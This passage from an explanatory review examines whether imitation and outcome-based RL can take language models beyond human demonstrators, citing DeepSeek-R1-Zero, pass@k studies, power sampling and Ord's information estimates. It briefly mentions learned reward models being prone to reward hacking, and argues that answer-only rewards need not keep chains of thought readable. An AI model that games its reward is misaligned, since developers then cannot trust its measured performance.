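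Their other two routes are skill denoising, which is the voting described above, and skill generalisation, in which the model combines things that different people know. They tested all three routes on a network of facts about fictional people and places. Simulated experts each knew part of the network and wrote paragraphs about it. Because the facts were fictional, the models could not have learned them in pretraining.

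In the denoising test, each expert got a random selection of facts right and made random errors on the rest. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts, GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of 0, but only about 20% at a temperature of 1. In the selection test, the experts specialised in different clusters of facts and wrote more about what they knew. With enough experts, the model answered almost perfectly even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts.

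Generalisation was harder. The model, a version of Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters, had to combine facts that no single expert knew. For example, one expert might know who a fictional composer's teacher was and another where that teacher was born, and the model had to give the teacher's birthplace. It recalled the separate facts almost perfectly and had been trained on 80,000 two-step facts that a single expert knew, but it answered only 34% of the cross-expert questions correctly, against 20% for a baseline that guessed from simple patterns in the data. Rephrasing the training paragraphs raised the model's score to 37%. Letting it write out the intermediate step raised the score to more than 60%, because each step then required only a fact that some expert had stated.

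By the definitions given earlier, denoising and selection can make a model better than the best demonstrator. Generalisation is a small step towards discovery, since the model gives correct answers that nobody in its training data knew, but those answers follow from facts people had already written down. Abreu and colleagues exclude the discovery of new skills from their framework.

### Errors that build up over long tasks

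An imitator can also perform worse than the people it imitates, as the imitation networks in AlphaGo and AlphaStar did. One reason is exposure bias, described earlier, in which one mistake tends to lead to others.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell gave a mathematical bound on this effect in 2010. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, and each bad step costs at most 1. In situations the demonstrator would reach, the imitator makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ per step. At worst, the first mistake ruins every step that follows. The chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is at most $\epsilon$, and it can then ruin $T - t + 1$ steps, counting step $t$ itself. Adding this up over all the steps gives

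$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon\,(T - t + 1) = \epsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \;\le\; \epsilon T^2$$

So the worst-case loss grows with the square of the task's length. An imitator that makes one mistake in 10,000 steps could lose an average of up to half a step in a 100-step task, but up to about 50 steps in a 1,000-step task. If it could recover at once from every mistake, it would lose 0.01 and 0.1 steps, respectively. A common remedy is to let the imitator act and have the demonstrator show what to do in the situations the imitator reaches, but the demonstrator must be available during training.

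Dylan Foster and colleagues argued in 2024 that the quadratic bound makes plain imitation look worse than it is. They analysed cross-entropy, the loss that language models minimise. It adds up the log probabilities of each step, which gives the log probability of the whole demonstration. Training therefore reduces the chance that the imitator departs from the demonstrator anywhere in the task. If the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, and the imitator departs from this in 2% of attempts at the task, it loses at most 2% of the total reward available, whether the task has 100 steps or 1,000.

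Longer tasks do not necessarily require more demonstrations, provided that the total reward stays within a fixed range, as it does when a task is simply passed or failed, and the demonstrator's behaviour does not become harder to learn as tasks get longer. This result also assumes that the imitator can represent what the demonstrator does. AlphaGo's imitation network clearly could not, because it had no way to think ahead as its demonstrators did.

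Both results concern how far an imitator may fall short of its demonstrator and put no limit on how far it might get ahead. In the chess models, a low temperature removed some errors, while strange positions could cause others. Their games averaged about 38 moves, and for the two models trained on the weakest players, the gains outweighed the losses. That may not hold for tasks with thousands of steps.

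### Does predicting people take more than human ability?

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) gives a different reason to doubt that imitation stops at human level. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (GPTs are OpenAI's family of language models), he argues that predicting all the text on the internet is not a task whose difficulty "caps out as human intelligence", because text can be much easier to write than to predict.

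One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. The writer could choose 101 and 103, multiply them and write down 10,403 first. A model that predicts the text from left to right is given 10,403 and has to factor it, which is much harder than multiplying. Similarly, scientists write the results section of a paper after running the experiment, but a model that predicted their numbers in advance would have to understand the subject better than they did.

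This does not contradict Proposition 1, which compares the model with what the demonstrators wrote after a given piece of text, not with what they could have worked out from that text alone. By that measure, the author of the list factorises perfectly. Human writing contains many answers that people got by measuring, waiting or doing the easy half of a problem first, and a model that learned to predict those answers would have abilities its demonstrators lacked.

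Training on an extremely hard task may never get a model to master it. There is no known efficient method for factoring very large numbers on ordinary computers, and a model could reduce its loss much more easily by learning spelling, facts and style while treating the primes as random digits. The argument therefore removes one reason to expect a limit at human level, but it does not show how far a model trained on prediction will exceed that level.

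Predicting well is also different from performing well. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* points out that people use "GPT" for two things, one of which is better described as a simulator, a model that generates text by repeatedly sampling from its own predictions. Given the first half of a weak student's essay, a better predictor will continue it with more realistic mistakes. Predicting those mistakes might take exceptional insight, but the essay would be no better. To benefit from that insight, the user has to write a prompt that a good answer would naturally follow.

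### Can an imitator learn how to go on learning?

In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, the researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) says he thinks imitation has a limit that better prediction will not remove in practice. He distinguishes between copying what someone can do and copying how they get better at it. A person who spends 20 years in a field develops new concepts, each built on earlier ones. Byrnes thinks a language model could imitate a man called Joe as he is today, or Joe after a month of studying an introductory mathematics course. But he thinks it could not imitate how Joe learned during that month well enough to keep learning that way in a field that nobody has yet developed.

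Byrnes's main example is a deep Q-network, a 2013 RL system that learned to play Atari games. Suppose developers train a transformer to predict each move a Q-network makes while learning Breakout, from random play through a million rounds of improvement. They then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play on its own. Byrnes expects it to play about as well as the Q-network, but not to keep improving until it finds strategies that weren't in its training data. The Q-network improved because a program kept changing its weights. With its weights frozen, the transformer would have to reproduce the effect of millions of updates within the temporary calculations it makes while choosing a move to keep improving.

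He accepts that an ideal imitator could do this, because with unlimited computing power it could consider every possible program and find the learning algorithm that produced the moves. But a transformer can only learn what fits into a fixed number of layers of calculation, each building on the one before.

In the comments, several readers replied that a language model can write notes to itself in a chain of thought and build on them, so it is not restricted to one pass through its layers. Byrnes answered with another thought experiment, about a model trained on text with all traces of linear algebra removed and then given linear algebra textbooks to read while it works. He predicted that it would fail at problems that go beyond the books. It would need to understand matrices before it could understand eigenvectors, and because its weights would not have changed, it would have to make sense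 of everything again each time it produced a token. Its own notes would be as hard for it to follow as the textbooks. One reader replied that training could teach a model to write explanations suited to how it processes text. Byrnes acknowledged that nobody had run the experiment.

In a method called algorithm distillation, researchers train a transformer on records of RL agents improving at a task, in the hope that it will learn how to improve. Byrnes says this will not work. The papers he has read have not convinced him, because the transformer may only have learned the good strategies that appear late in the records. He suggests cutting off the records before the agent has finished improving, then checking whether the transformer gets better than anything it was shown. One commenter cited a graph from such a paper as a counterexample, then agreed that he had misread it. Another reported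 that a small network of an older type, trained to imitate a simple rule for choosing among slot machines over 50 steps, went on learning successfully up to step 100. That is a positive result, but the rule is far simpler than the ones Byrnes has in mind.

Byrnes had already argued a similar point about AlphaZero, in a debate over a plan to make AI safe by having it imitate people. His opponent said that distilling AlphaZero would be easy. Byrnes agreed that a transformer could copy AlphaZero as it was at any one moment, but he proposed a harder test. AlphaZero would train by self-play to an Elo rating of 2,500, and a transformer would get examples of its play at every stage up to that point. The transformer, now frozen, would then have to continue the trend to 3,500, which AlphaZero could reach by playing millions more games. His opponent agreed that this would fail with current methods,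 but thought a future imitator could do it if it had the same simulator and played about as many games.

Another participant described how a language model might carry out AlphaZero's method in text. It would write out a Go board with an estimated value for each point, consider its 14 best moves and the 14 best replies to each, and use the results to revise its first estimates. A leading model could read about 200 such boards at once. The model would then train on the revised estimates and repeat the process. Byrnes had no particular objection, because this plan changes the weights. He thought the improvement would come from the loop of searching and retraining, and that the process would no longer be pure imitation.

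How much the limit Byrnes describes matters depends on the work. One reader of Byrnes's 2026 post noted that ten years earlier, the same argument might have seemed to rule out programming tasks that take a person eight hours, which language models can now do. Byrnes replied that someone who had read two billion lines of code could do those tasks by recombining what they already knew. Another reader thought that even AI research might need few really new concepts, because existing ones allow so many useful improvements. If so, imitators could do a great deal of valuable work before reaching that limit.

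The argument also supports outcome-based RL less than it seems to. As one commenter pointed out, a transformer with fixed weights has the same number of layers whether its developers trained it by imitation or by RL. Byrnes agrees that his claim extends to models trained with RLVR, since their weights also stop changing once training ends. He thinks an AI needs some process that keeps updating its weights as it works in order to make open-ended discoveries, and he regards RL as one of several ways to build such a process.

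## Does outcome-based RL give reasoning models new abilities?

One way to find out what outcome-based RL adds is to apply it directly to a base model, which has only learned to imitate text. DeepSeek did this to create DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the forerunner of its R1 model. The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives a reason close to premise 1: human examples cap the performance of a model that copies human reasoning, and RL might find better ways to reason. R1-Zero's pretraining text already contained a great deal of human mathematics and code, so the model did not start from random behaviour as AlphaGo Zero did.

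RL greatly improved the model, but researchers disagree about what improved. Some think RL makes a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. Others report that RL-trained models find solutions the base model never finds.

### How DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned

DeepSeek told the model to write out its reasoning and then its answer, but did not specify how to reason. A program gave two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places. DeepSeek did not use a learned reward model for these tasks because it had found that such models are prone to reward hacking in large training runs.

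DeepSeek used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), one of the algorithms mentioned earlier that score each answer against its group's average. For each question the model writes $G$ answers, 16 in this case, which earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The score of answer $i$, called its advantage, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is 3.87 and the others get −0.26, so a rare success counts for more.

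The update adjusts the weights to increase

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)\;-\;\beta D$$

$\rho_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. Training pushes $\rho_i$ up when the advantage is positive and down when it is negative. The clip function holds $\rho_i$ between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, which removes the incentive to change any answer's probability too much at once. $D$ measures how far the model has drifted from a reference model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that drift is penalized. DeepSeek kept the penalty weak ($\beta = 0.001$) and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could move far from where it began.

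Training lasted 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. Taking the most common of several answers raised accuracy to 86.7%.

The answers also grew steadily longer, although DeepSeek did not reward length. The model began writing hundreds or thousands of tokens per problem, checking its results, reconsidering earlier steps and trying other approaches. At one point it suddenly started using the word "wait" much more often. After step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped, so some of the gain depended on the higher limit.

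### The case that RL only sharpens

An RL-trained model can score higher than its base model with one attempt per problem, yet solve fewer problems when both get many attempts. Suppose a base model solves problem A on 20% of attempts and problem B on 5%. After RL, it solves A on 90% of attempts and never solves B. With one attempt per problem, the base model averages 12.5% and the RL-trained model 45%. With six attempts, both average about 50%. With 100, the base model almost always solves both problems, while the RL-trained model solves only A.

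In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. They tested Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and versions of these models that other researchers had trained with RLVR. The mathematics benchmarks ranged from school word problems to the AIME. The models had up to 128 attempts at each problem in most cases, and up to 1,024 at some of the hardest.

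The RL-trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them once $k$, the number of attempts, reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems at $k = 128$. On the AIME, two stronger RL-trained models started almost 30% ahead of their base models but eventually fell behind. Tests on programming and on mathematics with images gave similar results.

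Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems. They then tested it on 821 others and on MATH500, an easier set.

| Model | New competition problems, pass@1 | New competition problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| After 150 steps of RL | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
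| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The gain on a single attempt came early in training, while the loss at 256 attempts started small and grew. The loss did not appear in every comparison. In a test of six RL algorithms, all six beat the base model at pass@256 on MATH500, and three did so on the new competition problems, though by less than one percentage point. These experiments are better evidence that RL failed to widen the range of problems the models could solve than that RL must narrow it.

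The base and RL-trained models solved mostly the same problems. On the AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of 30 problems at least once. The RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the RL-trained model solved 20, including one that the base model missed.

Yue and colleagues attribute the pattern to the huge number of possible texts a language model would have to explore. Almost any text far from what the base model would write is nonsense and earns no reward, so RL mostly reinforces answers the base model already gives. They suggest that larger training runs, better exploration or agents that interact with an environment might overcome this limit. Distillation from a stronger model did raise the score at every value of $k$ they tested.

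### What pass@k can and cannot show

A model can get the right answer by luck, and more attempts make that more likely. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of being right at least once.

To check whether the models were guessing, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, which the models solved on fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model solved 25 of the hardest school word problems and gave valid reasoning at least once for 24 of them. The RL-trained model also solved 25, with valid reasoning for 23. On the AIME, after removing questions that were easy to guess, they found valid reasoning for five of the six base-model solutions they could judge, and for four of the RL-trained model's six. The samples are small, but guessing apparently explains only a minority of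 the base models' successes. It explains even less in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests.

A score of zero is harder to interpret. If a model solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average, it has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Failure at pass@256 therefore doesn't show that the model can't solve the problem, and any claim that RL created an entirely new ability depends on how many attempts the researchers gave the base model.

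*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) formally defines expanded capability and improved efficiency by what a model could solve with unlimited attempts. RL expands a model's capability if the trained model can solve a problem that the base model would never solve, however often it tried. If both can solve it but the trained model does so more reliably, RL has only improved efficiency. No finite experiment can show that the base model would never solve a problem. In principle, it would eventually write any solution by accident, because a language model normally gives every token at least a tiny probability.

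Pass@k also counts a problem as solved when a user might be unable to tell which of the answers is correct. Someone with 256 proposed diagnoses, one of them correct, still needs to know which one it is. Yue and colleagues use pass@k to find out which problems a model can solve given many attempts, and do not present it as a measure of usefulness.

### Evidence that RL goes further

Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA reached the opposite conclusion in *ProRL* (2025). They continued RL for much longer than usual and reported that the trained model solved some tasks on which the base model failed at every attempt. They argue that RL can discover solutions the base model lacks if training lasts long enough and the tasks are unfamiliar. However, their graphs stop at 256 attempts, so the base model might still solve those tasks very rarely.

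Both findings could be right, because an average can hide gains and losses on different problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems during training. Some that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but more stopped being solvable, so the overall score did not show the gain. Some of the newly solved problems could be due to chance, since the base model would also have solved a few in another 256 attempts. Chance less easily explains a further experiment, in which training on only the problems with the lowest success rate raised pass@256 above the base model's score on two difficult benchmarks.

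The losses may come from a flaw in current training methods. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces them to problems that the base model solves only rarely. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 attempts contains no correct answer 85% of the time. Training can settle on a common wrong approach before the model samples the rare correct one. The paper proposes a way to preserve these rare solutions but does not claim that the method creates new ones.

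Newer tests on somewhat larger models have not settled the question. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found the same crossover in Qwen3-14B, where RL improved pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points but the base model was ahead at 64 attempts. It concludes that RL "does not expand" what the model can do, but one experiment that cost about three dollars is limited evidence for that claim. *LUMOS* (2026) compared RLVR with supervised fine-tuning at different sizes and found that RLVR's advantage in reasoning shrank substantially between 7 and 32 billion parameters. It interprets this to mean that RL builds real reasoning ability in small models but mostly makes larger ones more efficient.

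Larger base models seem to have more abilities for RL to draw out. According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), recent base models with 35 and 120 billion parameters can solve difficult tasks without being shown examples, even if infrequently. This result does not compare them with RL-trained versions of the same models, and outsiders cannot make that comparison for most leading commercial systems because the developers do not release the base models.

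RL seems more likely to add new abilities when it trains agents. *KARL* (2026), which used RL to train agents that search for and combine information, measured the best score among $k$ attempts. The trained agents solved tasks that the base model had not solved, and running several attempts in parallel took them past the base model's ceiling. If RL only made the base model more reliable at what it could already do, it should hardly change the best score when $k$ is large. The result agrees with Yue and colleagues' suggestion that interaction with an environment might matter.

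### Combining old skills into new ones

When a base model is tested on ordinary benchmarks, nobody knows exactly what it learned in pretraining. Controlled studies avoid this problem by first teaching a model certain skills and then testing whether RL can teach it to combine them.

*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) used supervised fine-tuning to train one version of a model on the component skills separately and another directly on the combined task. Both then received RL on the same data. For the model trained only on the components, RL still gave an advantage at up to 512 attempts per problem, which suggests that the model had learned to do something new. The model already trained on the combined task matched its RL-trained version by 32 attempts, so in that case RL had mostly made an existing skill more reliable. The study also found that RL could not teach the combined task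 when the component skills were too weak.

Models that know the component skills cannot always combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) trained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters by RL, either on separate skills or on tasks that combined them. The training problems were 5 to 10 in length, and the test problems went up to 30. Practising the skills separately did not teach the models to combine them well. For that, they needed rewards on combined tasks, which show how one skill affects the next.

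A model may solve longer problems by repeating a familiar way of combining skills more times, without learning a new one. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, separated these two possibilities using Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. They report that RL helped the model with unfamiliar problems in ways that pass@k does not show.

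These studies are evidence that RL can teach a model to combine skills in ways it hasn't seen, if it already has those skills and is trained on tasks that require combining them. None of them shows RL producing a skill with no precursor in the base model.

### A task with twenty steps

Much of the disagreement comes down to whether one looks at single steps or whole tasks. Suppose a task needs 20 correct steps in a row, and one mistake ruins it. If a base model gets each step right 10% of the time, its chance of finishing is

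$$0.1^{20} = 10^{-20}$$

or one success in a hundred billion billion attempts. If RL raises its accuracy to 95% per step, the chance becomes $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%.

The base model could already take every step, and RL made it do so more often. But on the whole task, the base model would fail at any practical value of $k$, while the trained model succeeds on about one attempt in three. Under the definition that allows infinitely many attempts, this is only an improvement in efficiency. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) instead distinguishes training that reweights already accessible behaviour from training that makes new behaviour reachable, and behaviour with a success rate of $10^{-20}$ is not accessible in practice.

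RL could not produce this improvement by training on 20-step tasks from the start, because no attempt would earn a reward. It could start with two-step tasks, which the base model completes once in 100 attempts. A group of 16 attempts would then contain a success about 15% of the time. As accuracy per step improved, the model would begin to complete three-step tasks, then longer ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls the exponential fall in success on longer tasks the "Multiplicative Barrier", and argues that models get past it in much this way, by improving on problems they can already solve.

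In real reasoning, unlike in the example, a model can notice a mistake and go back to fix it. At 90% accuracy per step, a model completes 20 steps correctly 12% of the time. If it also catches and corrects half its mistakes, its effective accuracy rises to 95% per step and its success rate triples to 36%. Teaching a model when to check its work, as RL seems to have done with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, could therefore greatly improve its success rate on long tasks, even if the model already knew how to check.

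Whether this counts as a new ability makes little difference to a developer's competitive position, because customers who want working software care whether the model finishes the job. Extra attempts can sometimes make up for poor reliability if a program can recognise a correct answer. In Yue and colleagues' test on new competition problems, the base model solved 69.1% with 256 attempts, while the trained model solved 25.1% with one. But no practical number of attempts would make up for a success rate of $10^{-20}$.

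The distinction matters more for premise 2, because if RL mainly improves how models use abilities from pretraining, another method might achieve the same improvement. It also matters for discovery, because RL can make a model reliable if it starts with a 10% chance of getting each step right, but if one step requires an idea that the model has no realistic chance of producing, RL has no success to reinforce.

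### Recovering the gain without RL

*Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) separates two uses of computing power in RL: discovering a better distribution of answers and training the model on it. Better sampling is an attempt to do the first without the second. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tried to draw better answers from base models without changing the weights or using a program to check the results.

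Their method, power sampling, raises the probability of each complete answer to a power, here 4, which makes likely answers much more likely. This differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens one token at a time. Suppose an answer can begin in two ways. Opening A leads to a single answer with probability 0.4, while opening B leads to three different answers with probability 0.2 each. At a temperature of 1/4, the probability of choosing A is $0.4^4 / (0.4^4 + 0.6^4)$, or about 16%. With power sampling, it is $0.4^4 / (0.4^4 + 3 \times 0.2^4)$, or about 84%. Power sampling therefore tends to avoid openings that are likely only because they lead to many individually unlikely answers.

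Karan and Du can't calculate the probability of every possible answer, so they approximate the result by repeated revision. The model writes a block of text, then rewrites everything after a random point in what it has written so far. The program tends to keep the new version if the base model assigns it a higher probability, and occasionally keeps a less likely one. After several revisions, the model writes the next block.

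The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. HumanEval tests programming, and GPQA consists of advanced science questions.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| RL with GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

On MATH500, power sampling closed 87% of the gap between the base model and the RL-trained one, and sampling at a low temperature alone closed 67%. Power sampling did better than RL on the coding benchmark HumanEval, but the RL-trained model was trained only on mathematics. Power sampling also produced more varied answers, so it did better than the RL-trained model when both had several attempts.

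The sampling method uses about 8.8 times as many tokens per answer as ordinary sampling, every time someone uses the model. The RL in this comparison was also modest. The trained model's answers averaged 671 tokens, hardly longer than the base model's 600, so the experiment does not show that sampling could reproduce the long reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

The size of any gap between a base model and its RL-trained version depends on how researchers test the base model. Qwen2.5-7B scored 34.5% on MATH500 in Yue and colleagues' tests and 49.8% in Karan and Du's. It scored 63.9% in a third study, where it always chose the most likely next token and another language model graded its answers. Base models often present answers badly, so part of the apparent gain from RL may come from learning to finish an answer in the expected format.

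In the third study, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues tried to reproduce the gain by steering the base model. They recorded the internal activity of reasoning models and sorted the models' sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning, such as checking a result or setting a smaller goal. For each kind, they learned a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that pushes the base model towards that behaviour when added to its internal calculations.

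The system then runs the base model and the reasoning model together on a problem. If both predict the same next token, the system writes it. If their predictions differ, the system uses the reasoning model's activity to determine which kind of reasoning is needed, and adds the matching vector to the base model before continuing.

For four models trained purely by RL, steering only about 5–12% of tokens closed an average of 76% of the gap on three mathematics benchmarks. Random vectors made the base model worse, so the learned directions mattered. For four models distilled from R1, steering closed only 11% of the gap. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already has, whereas distillation can add new ones. They acknowledge that their vectors may have failed to capture what the distilled models learned.

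Steering also did worse than its 76% average with larger models on harder problems. In a 32-billion-parameter model, it closed 94% of the gap on school word problems but 60% on MATH500, where it raised the base model's score from 61.1% to 81.8%, compared with 95.8% for the RL-trained model. It closed 49% of the gap on another set of competition problems. A developer could not use this method to avoid RL, because the system learns its vectors from the RL-trained model's answers and uses that model at every token.

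## How much does RL contribute to frontier models, and what does more of it cost?

The sampling and steering experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters. Frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, are usually much larger and get far more RL. Their developers publish little about training, so estimates of RL's contribution are mostly indirect. The best-known estimate starts from how little information a pass-or-fail reward contains.

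### One bit per attempt

Information theory measures information in bits. If a model assigned probability $p$ to an event, seeing it happen supplies $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a fair coin toss supplies one bit. The philosopher Toby Ord applied this measure to AI training in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025).

GPT-4 has about 100,000 possible tokens, so each token of training text gives an untrained model about 16 bits of information. Once the model has learned how common each token is, this falls to about 11 bits. Ord estimates that it is about 3 bits late in pretraining, when the model can predict most text fairly well.

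In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the model gets one result for each attempt. If it passes with probability $p$, the average information in the result is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is one bit when $p$ is 50%, 0.47 bits at 10% or 90%, and 0.08 bits at 1%. The attempt may also be very long. The first version of DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem, and a later version used about 23,000. For longer work, Ord used software tasks from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. METR let OpenAI's o3 model use up to 16 million tokens per task, and Ord guesses that the model wrote about a million of them.

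| Training | Tokens per signal | Most information per token |
|---|---|---|
| Start of pretraining | 1 | 16 bits |
| Late pretraining | 1 | About 3 bits |
| RL on competition mathematics | Over 10,000 | 0.0001 bits |
| RL on long software tasks | About 1,000,000 | 0.000001 bits |

Ord concludes that the move from pretraining to RL cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

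These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord warns against reading too much into them. A reward for partial success could supply more than one bit. Information also varies in value, since knowing whether a solution worked is worth much more than knowing the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. He suspects that RL's inefficiency mostly limits how broadly a model learns. During pretraining, a model learns about fashion and the Ming dynasty even if its developer only wants it to write code, whereas RL mainly improves the skills that developers choose to train.

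### RL compared with longer reasoning

Ord also estimated how much compute (computing power) RL needs for a given gain. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it published charts of AIME accuracy against RL compute and against inference compute, which the model uses while answering. A roughly hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while a similar increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%.

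The RL line was about half as steep as the inference line on a logarithmic scale, so RL needed twice as many tenfold increases in compute for the same gain. By this estimate, it takes 10,000 times more RL compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute. OpenAI's chart for o3 was similar, with a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute raising accuracy from about 26% to 88%.

RL can still be a better use of money than inference, because a developer pays for training once but for inference every time someone uses the model. In Ord's example, RL starts at 1% of the cost of pretraining, so ten times more RL raises the total training cost only from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the cost of pretraining. Ord therefore expected the cheap gains to run out soon after October 2025.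 He estimated that another improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times more RL.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply from a research organisation that tracks AI trends, recommends taking the 10,000 figure "with a grain of salt" because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes and Ord was reading slopes from a few points. Better training methods can also make the slope steeper. In one published comparison, a newer RL recipe improved more than twice as fast as GRPO, though the comparison used much less compute than OpenAI did.

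Epoch AI agrees that much of RL's benefit comes from letting models reason productively for longer, which is expensive to run. But it estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. To score about 27% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. Each token cost more with GPT-5.2, so the total cost fell by a factor of about three.

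### Byrnes's case that imitation still does most of the work

Steven Byrnes doubts that imitation can teach a model to keep learning, but he argued in July 2026 that language models still owe most of their abilities to imitation. He thinks RL contributes far less, though he says it would be absurd to deny that its contribution is important.

He uses the information estimates to calculate that if RL took half of a model's training compute, it might supply only 0.01% of the information. He also measures how much each stage of training narrows down the possible outputs, counting one bit for each doubling of the chance of success. Suppose random text would solve a problem with probability $10^{-100}$, imitation raises the chance to 0.1%, and RL raises it to 90%. Imitation has then contributed about 322 bits and RL about 10.

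By that measure, RL's share grows on long tasks. In the earlier example of a 20-step task, RL contributed about 65 bits. Byrnes replies that random text would also be far less likely to succeed on a longer task, so imitation would still contribute most of the bits.

Byrnes also argues that RL has not completely changed models, because people can still read most of their chains of thought. Imitating human text makes a model's reasoning readable, but rewarding the final answer does nothing to keep it that way, so he would expect much stranger reasoning if RL had changed models completely. One reader objected that a model could acquire new ways of thinking and still express them in ordinary words, as human experts do. Byrnes agreed that this was possible and said he was claiming only that RL could not have transformed the whole model while leaving its reasoning readable.

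Byrnes also notes that developers still buy human demonstrations, especially experts' worked reasoning, though he could not find out how much they spend on these compared with RL tasks. At least one data supplier, Scale AI, has shifted towards RL. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, quotes a manager there who said that RL was involved in more than half of the company's training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. That is a share of one company's projects, so it is weak evidence about how much compute goes to RL.

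### Why a few bits can matter

The number of bits does not measure how useful they are. One reader of Byrnes's post noted that a program for training a model by RL takes only about 500 lines of code. Knowing how to reason might likewise take little information and still matter far more than thousands of facts about bakeries. Byrnes originally wrote that an hour of RL should contribute much less to a model's capabilities than an hour of imitation. After readers objected, he changed "capabilities" to "information content", a much weaker claim.

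DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME rose about fivefold over a training run of about 5.3 million attempts, at 512 per step. Each reward for a correct answer carried at most one bit of information, so together these rewards contained at most about 670 kilobytes, less than many phone photographs.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such a small amount of information may help a model choose good strategies more often, which takes far less information than learning mathematics from nothing. The study compared the strategies that a 14-billion-parameter model used on 240 questions before and after RL. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. In 12.7% of its answers, the trained model used a strategy that had not appeared in the base model's 16 attempts, though the base model might have used some of these strategies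 if it had made more attempts.

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, published a longer explanation two days after Byrnes's post. He had initially accepted Ord's reasoning but could not reconcile it with how quickly RL works. Language models often improve noticeably within ten steps of RL, while ten steps of pretraining achieve almost nothing. He also reports that RL works better than fine-tuning a model on its own successful answers, even though this fine-tuning supplies a target at every token.

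Millidge attributes the difference to how relevant the information is to the task. Most of the information in next-token prediction concerns wording and other details that hardly affect whether an answer is right. An RL reward contains very little information, but all of it concerns success at the task if the reward measures the right thing.

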